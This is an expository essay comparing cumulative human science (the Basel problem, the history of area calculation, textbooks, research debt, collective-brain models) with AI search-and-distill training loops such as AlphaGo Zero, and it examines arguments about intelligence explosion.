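# Cumulative human science as a precedent for AI search-and-distill loops

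## What the human precedent is and why it is cited about AI

Each generation of scientists spends years finding results, teachers and textbook writers condense those results into courses, and the next generation starts from there. Some AI systems improve through a similar training loop of search and distillation. Several writers have used the history of science to predict how far such training can go, but they disagree about what that history shows.

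The Basel problem is a convenient example of the human side. It asks for the exact value of 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …, the sum of the reciprocals of all the square numbers. The problem dates from at least 1644, and Freiberger's *The Basel problem* lists Leibniz and three members of the Bernoulli family among those who worked on it without success. Jakob Bernoulli showed in 1689 that the sum is finite, according to That's Maths' *The Basel Problem* (2021), but nobody could give its value more exactly than "roughly 1.645". Adding up terms was little help, since the first thousand give only two correct decimal places. Leonhard Euler found the answer, π²/6, in 1734 or 1735 (the two accounts differ by a year), after complaining in a letter that repeated efforts had brought him only approximations.

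A student who has met the power series for the sine can now get there in a few lines. The series gives

sin x / x = 1 − x²/6 + x⁴/120 − …

The same function is zero at x = ±π, ±2π, ±3π and so on. If one factorises it by its roots, as one would a polynomial, it becomes

(1 − x²/π²)(1 − x²/4π²)(1 − x²/9π²) …

Multiplying this out gives an x² coefficient of −(1/π²)(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …). The same coefficient in the series is −1/6, so 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6. Freiberger puts the mathematics within reach of A level students, who are mostly between sixteen and eighteen. Euler made the factorising step by analogy with ordinary polynomials. A full justification came later, and the student can take it from a book.

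The student has inherited the sine series, a good notation and, most importantly, the idea of writing one function in two ways and comparing the two, so nobody would conclude that the student is a better mathematician than Leibniz.

### Cumulative culture and the ratchet effect

Anthropologists and psychologists call this kind of inheritance *cumulative culture*, meaning knowledge and skill that build up over generations until no one person could have invented them alone. Derex (2026), in *Cumulative Culture*, traces the term to Michael Tomasello and colleagues, who introduced it in 1993 to explain why human tools and practices grow more complex over generations while those of other animals do not appear to. The *ratchet effect*, for which Derex cites a 2009 paper by Claudio Tennie and colleagues, means that people keep an improvement once somebody has passed it on. Later people build on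 it instead of rediscovering it, much as a mechanical ratchet turns one way and does not slip back.

Retention does not guarantee that a group will exceed what its members can do individually. Reindl and Tennie (2018), in *Young children fail to generate an additive ratchet effect*, asked children between four and six to build something as tall as possible from plasticine and sticks. Twenty-one children formed a baseline, and eighty took part one after another in chains of ten. The chains did not produce a construction beyond what children of that age could build individually.

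### Distillation and the search-and-distill loop

In machine learning, *distillation* means training a model to reproduce directly the results of a process that needs more computation. A chess engine, for example, ordinarily chooses a move by searching, which means playing out many possible continuations and scoring the resulting positions. In *From Grind to Grasp*, Sunehag (2026) of Google DeepMind describes a transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, trained on the values that an engine's search had assigned to moves. The transformer plays strongly without searching when it chooses a move. Sunehag also mentions a human parallel, in which a novice may need to calculate at length to understand a position that an expert understands almost at once.

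A single distillation is only a transfer. It becomes a loop when the trained model goes back to searching. *Search*, in the broad sense, is spending extra time, attempts or people on a problem to find a better answer than one quick attempt gives. A *search-and-distill loop* consists of repeated rounds in which search finds better answers, a learner trains on them, and that learner begins the next search. Three groups arrived at versions of this idea in 2017, and the best-known result is AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), an essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, goes through its training step by step. One full turn runs as follows:

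1. Start with a network, M₀. Given a board position, it outputs a probability for each available move (how likely a skilled player would be to choose it) and a probability that the player whose turn it is will win. It does this without looking ahead.
2. Add search. The program explores the tree of moves and countermoves, calling M₀ thousands of times to decide which branches are worth following. M₀ with search plays better than M₀ alone and costs far more per move.
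3. Let M₀ with search play 25,000 games against a copy of itself.
4. Train the network on those games, so that its move probabilities come closer to the ones the search arrived at and its estimates of who will win come closer to the actual results. The outcome is M₁, which is weaker than M₀ with search but stronger than M₀ alone.

The next turn adds search to M₁, and so on. Within 72 hours AlphaGo Zero could beat AlphaGo Lee, an earlier version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol, by 100 games to none. The gains ran out after 40 days and 29 million games, because the network could no longer get meaningfully better at predicting its own search. On the Elo scale of playing strength, a 400-point lead means odds of about ten to one. The final program was rated 5,185 with search, compared with 3,739 for AlphaGo Lee and the low 3,000s for the best humans. Its network alone was rated 3,055,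 roughly the level of a human professional.

That plateau is relevant to a dispute about what "cumulative" means. Derex reports that the field has no settled definition. The common criterion is that improvements accumulate across generations, but some recent work prefers open-endedness, the capacity to keep generating new and increasingly diverse things. AlphaGo Zero's training easily meets the common criterion if each network counts as a generation, but it was hardly open-ended, since it produced better and better play at one fixed game and then stopped.

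It is less clear whether the loop carries over to language models. A model would reason through a problem at length, and developers would then train a new model to give the answer without the long reasoning. In the Forethought essay, Ord found it plausible that many such rounds could take a model a long way, but said it was "not at all clear" the method would work. It might plateau early, need a larger model each time, or take too long per round. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, think it plausible that one part of the loop is already in use, with models that reason at length producing better training data for their successors.

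In principle, science has the same parts. Research is the search, textbooks and courses distill the results, and students who become researchers begin the next search. But search can also happen without distillation, as a recent case in mathematics shows. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that about 10,000 AI agents, running for 88 hours, had produced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow (the proof covers a version with an added smooth force). Sunehag discusses this alongside an argument the mathematician Terence Tao had made days earlier, that people work on such problems mainly to develop understanding, so a solution from inside a closed and enormously well-resourced AI system would add almost nothing to mathematics. Sunehag judges a proof by whether readers gain ideas or methods that reduce their work on related problems. Some of that followed quickly.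 One paper, posted the next day, built on the result with the help of a language model, and another gave a more accessible account of part of the construction. Until someone does that work, the results of the search have not been distilled for human mathematicians.

### What would count as a better mind

Whether a loop makes its learner more intelligent depends on what "more intelligent" means. Writers on AI often use a distinction from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), summarised in *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter. A *speed superintelligence* can do what a human does, only faster. A *collective superintelligence* consists of many smaller intellects, and one can improve it by adding more of them or organising them better. A *quality superintelligence* can do intellectual tasks that humans in practice cannot do at all, without necessarily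 being faster or better at the things they can do. Bostrom compares the difference between this last form and humans to the difference between humans and other animals.

Bostrom adds that the three forms differ in what they can do directly, but that any of them could eventually lead to the others. For instance, a sufficiently capable collective might design a better individual mind. So even if only the collective improved, it does not follow that individual minds can never improve.

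*Cognitive quality* is how well a single mind thinks, apart from its speed, the number of minds at work and the facts it has been taught. To compare two people's cognitive quality, one would give them the same schooling and the same problem, have them work alone, and allow the slower one extra time. If one of them still regularly finds solutions that the other cannot, their thinking differs in quality. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) uses a similar distinction from the psychologist Phillip Ackerman, between intelligence as process (how efficiently someone reasons) and intelligence as knowledge. A person can be intelligent but uneducated, or the reverse.

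The distinction between the quality of a mind and what it has been taught is not obviously sound, though. The student with the Basel problem has learned more than the fact that the answer is π²/6. Factorising a function by its roots is a way of thinking that will help with other problems. A chess expert's eye for a position is also acquired, and it changes which moves the expert considers. If learned methods count as part of the mind, teachers have been raising cognitive quality for as long as there have been schools. The claim that science never improved individual minds requires counting these methods as things taught instead. Cognitive quality is then whatever remains after subtracting all teaching, which may be little more than what a newborn has.

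### The argument, and the opposite lesson

The human precedent figures prominently in the dispute over whether AI could cause an *intelligence explosion*, in which AI systems able to improve AI systems would set off runaway growth in ability. François Chollet, the creator of the deep-learning library Keras, argued in a 2017 essay that no such explosion is possible. In a summary quoted in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, he describes human intelligence as "contained not in our brain but in our civilization", and civilisation as a system that has long been improving itself. *The intelligence explosion revisited* (2018) distinguishes an individual's cognitive capacity, which it says has not changed much, from *techne*, a more general ability to solve problems with the help of technology and similar aids. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) likewise places a significant portion of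 human intelligence outside individual brains, in knowledge that people hand down through language, institutions and artefacts.

The argument under test joins claims of this kind into one chain. It is a reconstruction, and none of the writers just named need accept every link:

1. Science is a search-and-distill loop.
2. The loop ran for centuries without raising the cognitive quality of individual people.
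3. So distillation raises the point from which a mind starts, and does not improve the mind.
4. AI search-and-distill loops share the structure of science.
5. So they share its limit: each round gives a system that starts from more knowledge and thinks no better than the last.

Premise 2 is an empirical claim, and the record of measured intelligence is relevant to it. The step to premise 3 generalises from a single case, inferring what distillation cannot do for any learner from what it did not do for people. Premise 4 depends on how similar in structure two processes must be for a limit on one to apply to the other. A course of study and a training run play the same role in the loop, but they act on very different things.

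The same history can also be read the other way. In *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that studies risks from advanced AI, points out that the civilisation of 2017 could be said to have "magic" from the viewpoint of 1517. Five centuries is very little time for the brain to evolve, so nearly all of the difference must come from what people accumulated and passed on. If premise 2 is entirely right, minds of unchanged quality were enough to get from 1517 to 2017, and a loop that improves only the starting point can still transform what a civilisation can do. In Bostrom's terms, collective intelligence can keep growing after quality has reached a ceiling.

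The size of this effect complicated Genewein and colleagues' attempt to define superintelligence by comparison with humans. Education, textbooks and technology keep making people more capable, so the human standard keeps rising. They therefore tied the comparison to a fixed date. By their definition, a superintelligence has to outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology and cultural artefacts of 2010. They also consider it unlikely that AI, at least in collectives, will level off near human intelligence. *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence* (2024) raises the possibility that a cumulative culture of AI systems has already begun to form on the internet from data that humans and AIs generate together.

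There are three views on these two lessons. The first is that knowledge can keep growing without better minds, because connected people form what Michael Muthukrishna and Joseph Henrich call a *collective brain*, and that AI loops could advance in the same way. The second is that growth gets harder as knowledge accumulates, because each newcomer has more to learn before adding anything (the economist Benjamin Jones's *burden of knowledge*), and that AI loops may face a similar burden. The third is that human history is a poor guide to AI loops, because training changes an AI system more deeply than study changes a person.

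## How science turns many years of research into a few years of study

All three views depend on the fact that a student can learn in weeks what took researchers decades or centuries to find. One reason is that someone who has the answer does not need to look for it. Another is that other people have made the answer easier to learn. A student who had to learn from Euler's own papers, and from the papers Euler had learned from, would need far more than a few lines to solve the Basel problem.

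Some of this happens without anyone planning it. Gruber, Chimento and colleagues (2022), in *Efficiency fosters cumulative culture across species*, describe a bottleneck in how behaviour is passed on. Only part of what one generation knows reaches the next, so forms that are easier to learn are more likely to survive. Most of their examples are animals, such as homing pigeons whose routes became straighter as experienced birds flew with new ones. In science, this also happens partly on purpose. Methods for finding the area under a curve are a good example because the early ones are well documented.

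### The area under a curve, from Archimedes to the classroom

One example is finding the area between the curve y = xⁿ and the horizontal axis from x = 0 to x = b, where n is a positive whole number. For n = 1, the region is a triangle with area b²/2. For n = 2, the curve is a parabola, and Archimedes solved this case in the third century BC.

He did not think of it as an area under a graph. He took a parabolic segment, the region that a straight line cuts off from a parabola, and proved that its area is 4/3 that of the inscribed triangle with the same base and vertex. In one of his proofs he fills the segment with triangles. The first triangle leaves two gaps. A triangle in each gap has one eighth of the area of the first, so the pair adds a quarter. The next four triangles add a sixteenth, and so on:

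1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + … = 4/3

We can get from there to the area under y = x² by cutting the parabola with a horizontal line at height b². The inscribed triangle has base 2b and height b², so its area is b³, and the segment's area is four-thirds of that, or 4b³/3. The rectangle around the segment has area 2b³, which leaves 2b³/3 under the curve. Half of that lies on each side of the vertical axis, so the area from 0 to b is b³/3.

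The argument relies on the factor of one eighth, which is specific to the parabola, so it does not work for y = x³. Pierre de Fermat noticed this in the seventeenth century. *Foreshadowings of calculus* (Stedall, 2008) translates a treatise in which Fermat remarks that Archimedes used a geometric progression (a series like the one above, with a constant ratio between terms) for only one parabola. Fermat wondered whether this was because that progression could hardly be extended to other curves.

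Bonaventura Cavalieri, working a little before that treatise, used what he called *indivisibles*. He compared two figures by comparing all the parallel lines that run across them, and so found an unknown area from a known one. According to Fukada (2007), in *Proof of Cavarieli's Proposition on the Quadrature of the General Parabola*, he worked out the areas for single-digit values of n and could only conjecture the general rule. With b = 1 the areas run 1/3, 1/4, 1/5 and so on up to 1/10 for n = 9, so the pattern is hard to miss. Proving it for every n is another matter. Fukada does so with Cavalieri's own indivisibles and one extra tool, mathematical induction, which he credits to Cavalieri's near contemporary Blaise Pascal. (Induction proves infinitely many cases at once by showing that each case follows from the one before.)

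Fermat himself was not really working case by case. Stedall reports that he and Gilles de Roberval both had the rule for all positive whole n by 1636. Fermat's later treatise, which he put together in 1658–59, contains a neater method. *Fermat's Determination of the Area under x^n* sets it out in modern notation. Choose a number r slightly below 1 and mark the points b, rb, r²b, r³b and so on, which crowd together towards zero. Put a rectangle on each interval, as tall as the curve is at the interval's right-hand end. The rectangle that starts at rᵏb and runs back towards zero has width rᵏb(1 − r) and height (rᵏb)ⁿ, so its area is

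bⁿ⁺¹(1 − r) r⁽ⁿ⁺¹⁾ᵏ

These areas form a geometric progression, and their sum is

bⁿ⁺¹(1 − r)/(1 − rⁿ⁺¹) = bⁿ⁺¹/(1 + r + r² + … + rⁿ)

The rectangles stick out a little above the curve. As r approaches 1, they become thinner and the excess disappears, while each of the n + 1 terms in the last denominator approaches 1. The area is therefore bⁿ⁺¹/(n + 1).

Fermat's clever step was to use rectangles of unequal width. With equal widths, one has to add up 1ⁿ + 2ⁿ + 3ⁿ + …, and the formula for that sum is different for every n. The areas of his rectangles form a geometric progression for every n. He applied the same method to the curves y = 1/xⁿ, except y = 1/x, where the rectangles all have the same area and the sum grows without limit.

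Calculus replaces all of this with the principle that the area under a curve grows at a rate equal to the curve's height. For the area under xⁿ from 0 to x, moving the right-hand edge a small distance h adds a strip of width h whose height lies between xⁿ and (x + h)ⁿ. The added area divided by h also lies between those two heights, so it approaches xⁿ as h shrinks. The area is therefore given by the function that starts at zero and changes at the rate xⁿ. A student who has reached this point already knows that xⁿ⁺¹ changes at the rate (n + 1)xⁿ, and can write down the area from 0 to b as bⁿ⁺¹/(n + 1).

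This reasoning (the *fundamental theorem of calculus*) also works for curves that are not powers of x. With it, a student can show in one line that the area under one arch of the sine curve is exactly 2. A student who knows logarithms can also use it for y = 1/x, Fermat's exception.

Fermat had methods for finding tangents, which give a curve's rate of change, and methods for finding areas, but he left no record of connecting the two. Cavalieri's indivisibles would have made the connection harder to find. *Is mathematical history written by the victors?* (2013) points out that an indivisible has one dimension fewer than the figure it belongs to. The indivisibles of a region are lines, which have no area, so adding one does not make the region grow. The fundamental theorem of calculus needs a thin strip that does have area. Mathematicians therefore had to give up a concept that had solved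 several separate cases in order to bring those cases under one rule.

| Step in the older work | What the student does now |
|---|---|
| Fill a parabolic segment with triangles and find their ratio | Skips it, since the ratio is special to the parabola |
| Prove that the area can be neither more nor less than 4/3 of the triangle | Relies on the general theory of limits |
| Work upwards from n = 3 to n = 9 | Puts n into one formula |
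| Choose interval widths that produce a geometric progression, then sum it | Reverses a known rule for rates of change |

The student does need some things that Archimedes managed without, including algebraic notation, the idea of a function and the rules for rates of change. These probably take longer to teach than the argument with triangles. They are worth learning because they are also used in mechanics, probability and many other subjects, so the time spent teaching them is spread over thousands of results.

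### The work between the discovery and the lesson

Turning the fundamental theorem into a lesson took further work. Klyve (2023) shows some of this work on a small scale in *Beyond Riemann Sums*, which adapts part of Fermat's treatise into a project for first-year calculus students and includes notes for instructors that explain his choices.

The first step was to leave things out. Most of researchers' failed attempts never reach a course, and a student who wants the answer to the Basel problem doesn't need the many failed attempts to solve it. Klyve also cut an idea that had worked in Fermat's argument, *adequality*, which seems to mean something like two quantities being equal in the limit. Klyve spent a long time looking for a way to introduce it, but decided that the details were difficult for modern readers and added little to their understanding of area.

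Much of the shortening came from notation. Fermat defined his hyperbolas in a long sentence about ratios between powers of lines drawn parallel to the asymptotes. Klyve asks students to check whether the sentence describes the curve xⁿyᵐ = k. They can then manipulate the equation with ordinary algebra, whereas Fermat had to work through each ratio in words.

The proofs are shorter partly because some of the work has moved elsewhere. The argument about the thin strip takes a few lines because the student accepts that "closes in on" has a precise meaning and follows reliable rules. Mathematicians worked out those rules long after Newton and Leibniz, and students who want to learn them can take a separate course. This still saves work, because mathematicians need to prove a general theorem about limits only once, whereas Archimedes needed a new argument for each figure.

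Klyve's project has twelve tasks for students. In one, they take y = 1/x² and start the rectangles at x = 1, doubling the distance each time. The first three areas are 1, 1/2 and 1/4, and all the rectangles together have an area of 2. A later task replaces the numbers with letters and shows that the area beyond x = a is at most r/a, where r is the ratio between successive distances and is greater than 1. The last tasks let r approach 1, which brings the bound down to the true area, 1/a. A student who does the tasks in order follows most of Fermat's reasoning without having to come up with it.

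Klyve expects students to know algebra and to have seen a geometric series, and he would like them to have seen limits for the later tasks. Students with that preparation can do the project in one 75-minute class, plus homework and a short discussion before and after.

### What the student does not inherit

The same process removes things that a future researcher might want, such as how Archimedes found his results before he proved them. He explained this in a letter to Eratosthenes, now known as *The Method*, which was lost until scholars recovered it in 1906. He imagined cutting a figure into slices and balancing them on a lever against the slices of a simpler figure. Before the discovery, according to *The Method of Archimedes in the geometry of quadrics*, he had a reputation for being unclear about the motivation of his proofs, presumably to make himself look better. Readers could check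 that the parabolic segment is 4/3 of the triangle, but they couldn't see why anybody would have thought of 4/3.

The historian of science Thomas Kuhn, in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), thought that textbook writers have good practical reasons for misrepresenting history. On his account, scientists spend most of their time on *normal science*, solving puzzles within an accepted framework of theories, methods and model solutions (a *paradigm*). Occasionally a revolution replaces the framework, and textbooks have to be rewritten because the vocabulary, the problems and the standards for a good answer have changed. The new textbooks mention earlier scientists only where their work can be presented as a contribution to the current problems. Students come away believing that their predecessors were all working on today's questions and adding facts one at a time. Kuhn objected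 to this account as history, but not as a way of teaching science.

Chemistry textbooks tend to credit Robert Boyle with the definition of a chemical element. Kuhn says that Boyle was paraphrasing a traditional idea, and did so only to argue that elements don't exist. Newton credited Galileo with discovering that the constant force of gravity makes a body fall a distance that grows with the square of the time. Galileo's theorem does take that form within Newton's theory, but Galileo rarely mentioned forces when discussing falling bodies.

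The history of calculating areas has also been distorted. *Of pashas, popes, and indivisibles* (2025) criticizes an account of Cavalieri that many authors have copied in several languages, and calls it the Boyer–Kline distortion. Cavalieri never used the controversial technique of discarding negligibly small terms, although some of his phrases can sound as if he did. Later mathematicians knew his method mainly through Evangelista Torricelli, who had changed it by giving the indivisibles a width. Tracing a direct line from Archimedes through Cavalieri and Fermat to calculus is also misleading in places. The Mathematical Association of America notes that Fermat's treatise closely resembles the way teachers introduce integration today, but did not circulate until 1679, too late to have a profound effect on the development of calculus.

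If Kuhn is right that authors rewrite the textbooks after every revolution so that the past leads up to the present, a course of study will make science look like a ratchet whether or not it worked like one. He also gives a case in which chemistry lost an explanation. Chemists who believed in phlogiston, a substance that burning was supposed to release, could explain why the metals are so much alike. Lavoisier's theory replaced theirs and discouraged the question, and chemists neither asked nor answered it again until the twentieth century. How common such cases are is open to argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Revolutions* (2009) calls it controversial whether any revolution in Kuhn's strict sense has ever occurred. His observation about textbooks does not require one, though, as the Cavalieri case suggests.

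A course also has trouble passing on *tacit skill*, meaning know-how that its owner cannot fully put into words. Mesoudi, Laland and colleagues (2013), in *The Cultural Evolution of Technology and Science*, argue that someone who has only a finished artefact, such as a stone projectile point, can rarely work out how to make another by the same technique. They need to imitate the maker's actions or get instruction. A published proof or a set of experimental results seems similar, since it gives little indication of how the researcher chose the problem or knew when to abandon an approach. Doctoral students presumably learn much of this by working beside someone who already does it.

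Textbooks mostly distill what researchers found and include much less about how to search. If students do not become better at searching, this may be because nobody has distilled that skill for them, rather than because distillation cannot improve a mind.

### Thirty-seven centuries in thirteen years

One attempt to measure how much history a course of study covers is *Variable Cultural Acquisition Costs Constrain Cumulative Cultural Evolution* (Mesoudi, 2011), which compares the dates of mathematical ideas with the ages at which people in the UK learn them.

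| Idea | Origin, as Mesoudi gives it | Age at which people in the UK learn it |
|---|---|---|
| Counting and arithmetic | Babylonian scholars, about 2000 BC | 5–7 |
| Algebra | Arab scholars such as al-Khwarizmi | 11–14 |
| Calculus and mechanics | Newton and others, late 1680s | 16–18 |
| Measure theory (a general theory of length, area and volume) | Lebesgue, about 1900 | 22 at the earliest |

Students learn mathematics in the order it was invented, and a logarithmic curve fits the data with an R² of 0.97 (1 is a perfect fit). Mesoudi took this as evidence that later mathematicians have more to learn, then modeled how the effort of learning might eventually stop discovery.

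About 3,700 years passed between the first of these ideas, in 2000 BC, and the third, in the late 1680s. A pupil gets from one to the other in about 13 years of school, between the ages of five and eighteen, which is roughly 285 years of history for each year of school. The ratio is much lower from calculus to measure theory, where four years of study cover about 210 years of history, or a little over 50 years for each year of study.

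These ratios count calendar years rather than researcher-years, so they mix the amount of work done with the difficulty of teaching it. They therefore don't show that recent mathematics is five times as hard to compress. For most of those 3,700 years very few people were doing original mathematics, and some centuries may have contributed almost nothing to the syllabus. Later the numbers grew quickly. Mesoudi reproduces a curve in which the output of mathematical abstracts grew at 2.5% a year between 1868 and 1965, doubling about every 28 years. If output had always grown at that rate, the latest 28 years would contain as much work as all the earlier years put together. A century of modern mathematics therefore contains far more work to compress than a century of Babylonian mathematics.

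The 13 years on the other side of the ratio is also a rough figure, because pupils spend only part of that time on mathematics. If the subject took up a sixth of the timetable, the total would be about two years of full-time study. Pupils learn only a small selection of what people knew by 1690, chosen because it is useful or because later topics depend on it. The ratio also does not count teachers' time.

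The close fit is less impressive than it looks, because two series that both rise will often lie close to some smooth curve, and the result depends on which ideas one plots. Mesoudi remarks that master's students in the UK learn nothing that dates from after about 1900, which cannot be true in general. Some A level courses include Dijkstra's 1959 algorithm for finding the shortest route through a network. The algorithm is easy to learn, and it came late because there was little need for it before computers.

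Outside mathematics, students mostly do not learn ideas in the order they were developed. Few chemistry students work through alchemical theories of reactions before they learn stoichiometry (calculating the quantities that react). Biology students can learn the modern theory of how species change without mastering the earlier ones, and physics students can start with Newton's physics without studying Aristotle's. In some cases, the historical steps themselves did not each depend on the one before. For example, astronomers did not have to perfect Ptolemy's earth-centred system before Copernicus could propose his own. Mesoudi accepts that teaching may not follow the historical order in every field, and that even in mathematics, schools leave out abandoned ideas such as the Babylonians' base-60 numbers.

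Whether students can skip an old idea seems to depend on whether newer ideas build on it or replace it. Algebra builds on arithmetic, so students have to learn both. Chemistry students can skip the centuries of work that went into alchemy, because modern chemistry doesn't depend on it. Calculus courses are a mixture. According to Klyve, students today usually approximate areas with equal-width rectangles known as Riemann sums, after a mathematician born almost a century after Newton died. They learn the nineteenth-century definition before the seventeenth-century theorem because the theorem is easier to state in that order.

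### Knowledge that stays outside the head

Students don't have to learn everything their civilisation knows, because people can use some of that knowledge through tools without understanding it. Mesoudi, Laland and colleagues define knowledge as the potential to solve problems, and Mesoudi and colleagues distinguish the knowledge people hold in their brains from the knowledge in artefacts, texts and other external forms. Modern scientists rely on a great deal of this external knowledge. A textbook is useful only to a reader who understands it, but someone can find a moon of Jupiter through a telescope without knowing how to grind a lens. Similarly, someone who has never learned calculus can use mathematical software to find the area under x⁹, as long as they know that the problem requires an area.

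Software like this lets students produce more without necessarily understanding more. It also makes generations harder to compare. A student with a computer will outperform Fermat on almost any problem about areas, so a fair test of cognitive quality would have to give both of them a computer or neither.

External storage also makes knowledge less likely to be lost. Polynesian sailors used sophisticated astronomical knowledge to navigate the Pacific, but Mesoudi and colleagues observe that such knowledge is easily lost in a society without writing or scientific institutions. In an earlier paper of his own, Mesoudi says that schooling, printing and the internet have made learning easier, though he concedes that the way his model represents this has less empirical support than the rest of the model.

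### Research debt

A result can sit in a journal for years without anybody making it easy to learn. *Research Debt* (Olah and Carter, 2017) named this problem by analogy with technical debt, the problems programmers leave for later when they write software quickly. Research debt builds up when nobody does the work of explaining research. It includes poor explanations, bad notation, ideas that even their discoverers have not fully digested, and so much new work that newcomers cannot tell what deserves their attention.

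They compare the effort of writing an explanation with the effort of understanding it. An author can spend more time making a paper clear or leave more of the work to readers, each of whom must then do it separately. Suppose a paper has 1,000 readers and a hundred extra hours of writing would save each of them one hour. The field gains 900 hours overall, although the author loses 100. In a group of N researchers who all try to follow one another's work, each person has one explanation to write and N − 1 to read. The effort per person is roughly a + bN, where a is the effort of explaining and b the effort of understanding one colleague. As the group grows, bN becomes the larger term, and people respond by specialising. Better explanations lower b, so a larger group can follow one another's work.

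Olah and Carter compare learning mathematics to climbing a mountain that each generation makes a little taller, and claim that the climb "could be massively easier". They do not measure how much easier, which matters because some of a subject's difficulty must be inherent, and better writing will not remove it. The history of finding areas partly supports their claim. An argument that Fermat's readers had to extract from Latin geometry now takes one class and some homework to learn. But mathematicians took many years to find the notation and concepts that make this possible.

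They claim that this kind of work is itself close to research. A good explanation often transforms an idea, and finding the transformation can take as much effort and understanding as the original discovery. The fundamental theorem, for example, was a major discovery that also made the older results easier to teach. In AlphaGo Zero, the step from search to distillation was a fixed training procedure that the designers could repeat as often as they liked. In science, someone has to search for a shorter explanation and may not find one.

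People who do not understand the field therefore cannot do the job, and a single textbook author does not have time to rethink every idea from scratch. Olah and Carter started from machine learning, a field that, according to the Topos Institute's *Distilling Research at Scale* (2025), was introducing new methods rapidly without authoritative sources. Their essay appeared in *Distill*, a journal they helped create for such work. In their experience, plenty of people wanted to explain research but had no career path for it, because their colleagues did not count an explanation as a research contribution. They doubted that researchers were being deliberately obscure or disliked explaining things.

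## The case that knowledge can grow without better minds

Good teaching lets newcomers start further ahead, but someone still has to add something new. Muthukrishna and Henrich (2016), in *Innovation in the collective brain*, argue that this depends mostly on how many people learn from one another, and much less on whether any of them is exceptional. They compare a society to a brain and its members to neurons, and argue that an invention no more depends on one particular genius than a thought depends on one particular neuron. In the LSE press release *Our collective genius and why we are all getting smarter* (2016), Muthukrishna advised innovators to be "social rather than smart". He accepted that people differ in raw skill, but thought that exposure to unfamiliar ideas explains more of the difference between famous innovators and everyone else.

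### Luck, recombination and small improvements

Many inventions began with an accident. Percy Spencer noticed that radar microwaves had melted a chocolate bar in his pocket, which led to the microwave oven. Charles Goodyear accidentally touched rubber to a hot stove and found that it hardened instead of melting. Muthukrishna and Henrich point out that Goodyear already knew about the rubber industry's problems from a company he had dealt with, so he could see why the accident mattered.

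Other new ideas combine old ones. Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace both arrived at natural selection. Both had read Thomas Malthus's essays and Robert Chambers's book on the history of creation, and both had travelled widely among islands. A shared discovery is less surprising when two people start with the same ideas and experience. Fermat and Roberval, who both had the rule for the area under xⁿ by 1636, may be a similar case.

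Much invention is also just gradual improvement. At least 22 people made incandescent light bulbs before Edison and Swan, who are famous for the version that sold.

Muthukrishna and Henrich admit that they rely on examples because nobody has systematically analysed a random set of innovations. We can't infer from a list of lucky discoveries what share of all discoveries were lucky. The later *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* nevertheless makes the stronger claim that large leaps typically come from luck and recombination, and rarely from reasoning about causes.

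### Henrich's model

The older, mathematical part of the case comes from Henrich (2004). *Demography and Cultural Evolution* models a single skill, such as making fishing nets, in a group of N learners. Each person's skill level is a number z, and the group's average is z̄. In every generation, all N newcomers try to copy the most skilled person of the previous generation. Most fall short, because they can see what the expert does but have to guess at the rest. Occasionally someone does better than the expert, through a lucky mistake or a successful experiment.

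Henrich describes the spread of results with a *Gumbel distribution*, a lopsided bell curve with a long tail towards high values. If β measures the width of the curve, its average lies 0.577β above its peak. The best of N people drawn from it is, on average, β ln N above the group's average (ln is the natural logarithm). We can now work out how much the group's average skill changes in one generation:

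1. The most skilled person has a skill of z̄ + β ln N.
2. The most common result of copying that person falls short by an amount α. The average copy is 0.577β better than the most common one, so the newcomers' average is z̄ + β ln N − α + 0.577β.
3. Subtracting the old average, z̄, gives the change:

Δz̄ = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

The parameter α is the systematic loss in copying, so a low α means high transmission fidelity. A wider spread in learners' mistakes (a higher β) helps the group, because more of those mistakes turn out to be improvements and the next generation copies only the best result.

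Suppose α = 7 and β = 1. About one copy in 1,100 is then better than the original. With 300 learners, there is roughly a 24% chance that anyone surpasses the expert, and average skill changes by −7 + 0.577 + 5.704 = −0.72 per generation. With 3,000 learners the chance is about 94%, and skill rises by 1.58 per generation. Setting the change to zero gives the threshold

N = e^(α/β − 0.577) = e^6.423 ≈ 616

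Below about 616 learners, the group gradually loses the skill. The threshold is higher for a skill that is harder to copy:

| Copying loss (β = 1) | N = 300 | N = 800 | N = 3,000 | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α = 7 | −0.72 | +0.26 | +1.58 | about 616 |
| α = 8 | −1.72 | −0.74 | +0.58 | about 1,674 |

Henrich assumes that cognitive abilities are the same in all human groups, so the 3,000 learners are no better at learning or inventing than the 300. The differences within a row of the table come only from the number of learners. N is the number of people who share information, which can be much larger than the population of one village if villagers often meet outsiders.

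Population has a rather weak effect because it enters as a logarithm. Multiplying N by ten adds 2.3β to the change per generation, whether the group grows from 300 to 3,000 or from three million to thirty million.

### Experiments on group size

In the laboratory, researchers can randomly assign people to large or small groups, so that the groups do not differ systematically in ability. Muthukrishna and Henrich describe three independent sets of such experiments, including one by Maxime Derex and colleagues (2013) and one by Muthukrishna and colleagues (2014). On sufficiently complex tasks, skill built up over successive generations of participants when they could learn from more people. Where the task allowed it, participants also combined what they had learned from several people. The 2014 study also tested how skill is lost, by starting with a generation of experts. Skill fell faster and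 settled at a lower level when newcomers had fewer people to learn from. Group size may have little effect on simple tasks, since anyone can copy them accurately.

In a later experiment, reported in *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs* (Derex, Edmiston and colleagues, 2024), 570 participants combined virtual items to make tools, then combined the tools to build totem poles. Some worked for 25 minutes in 53 groups of two and 38 groups of four. Group members could look up recipes the others had discovered, but they still had to make each tool themselves before using it. Scores rose with group size, and also over generations in separate chains of four people, where each person inherited the previous person's recipes.

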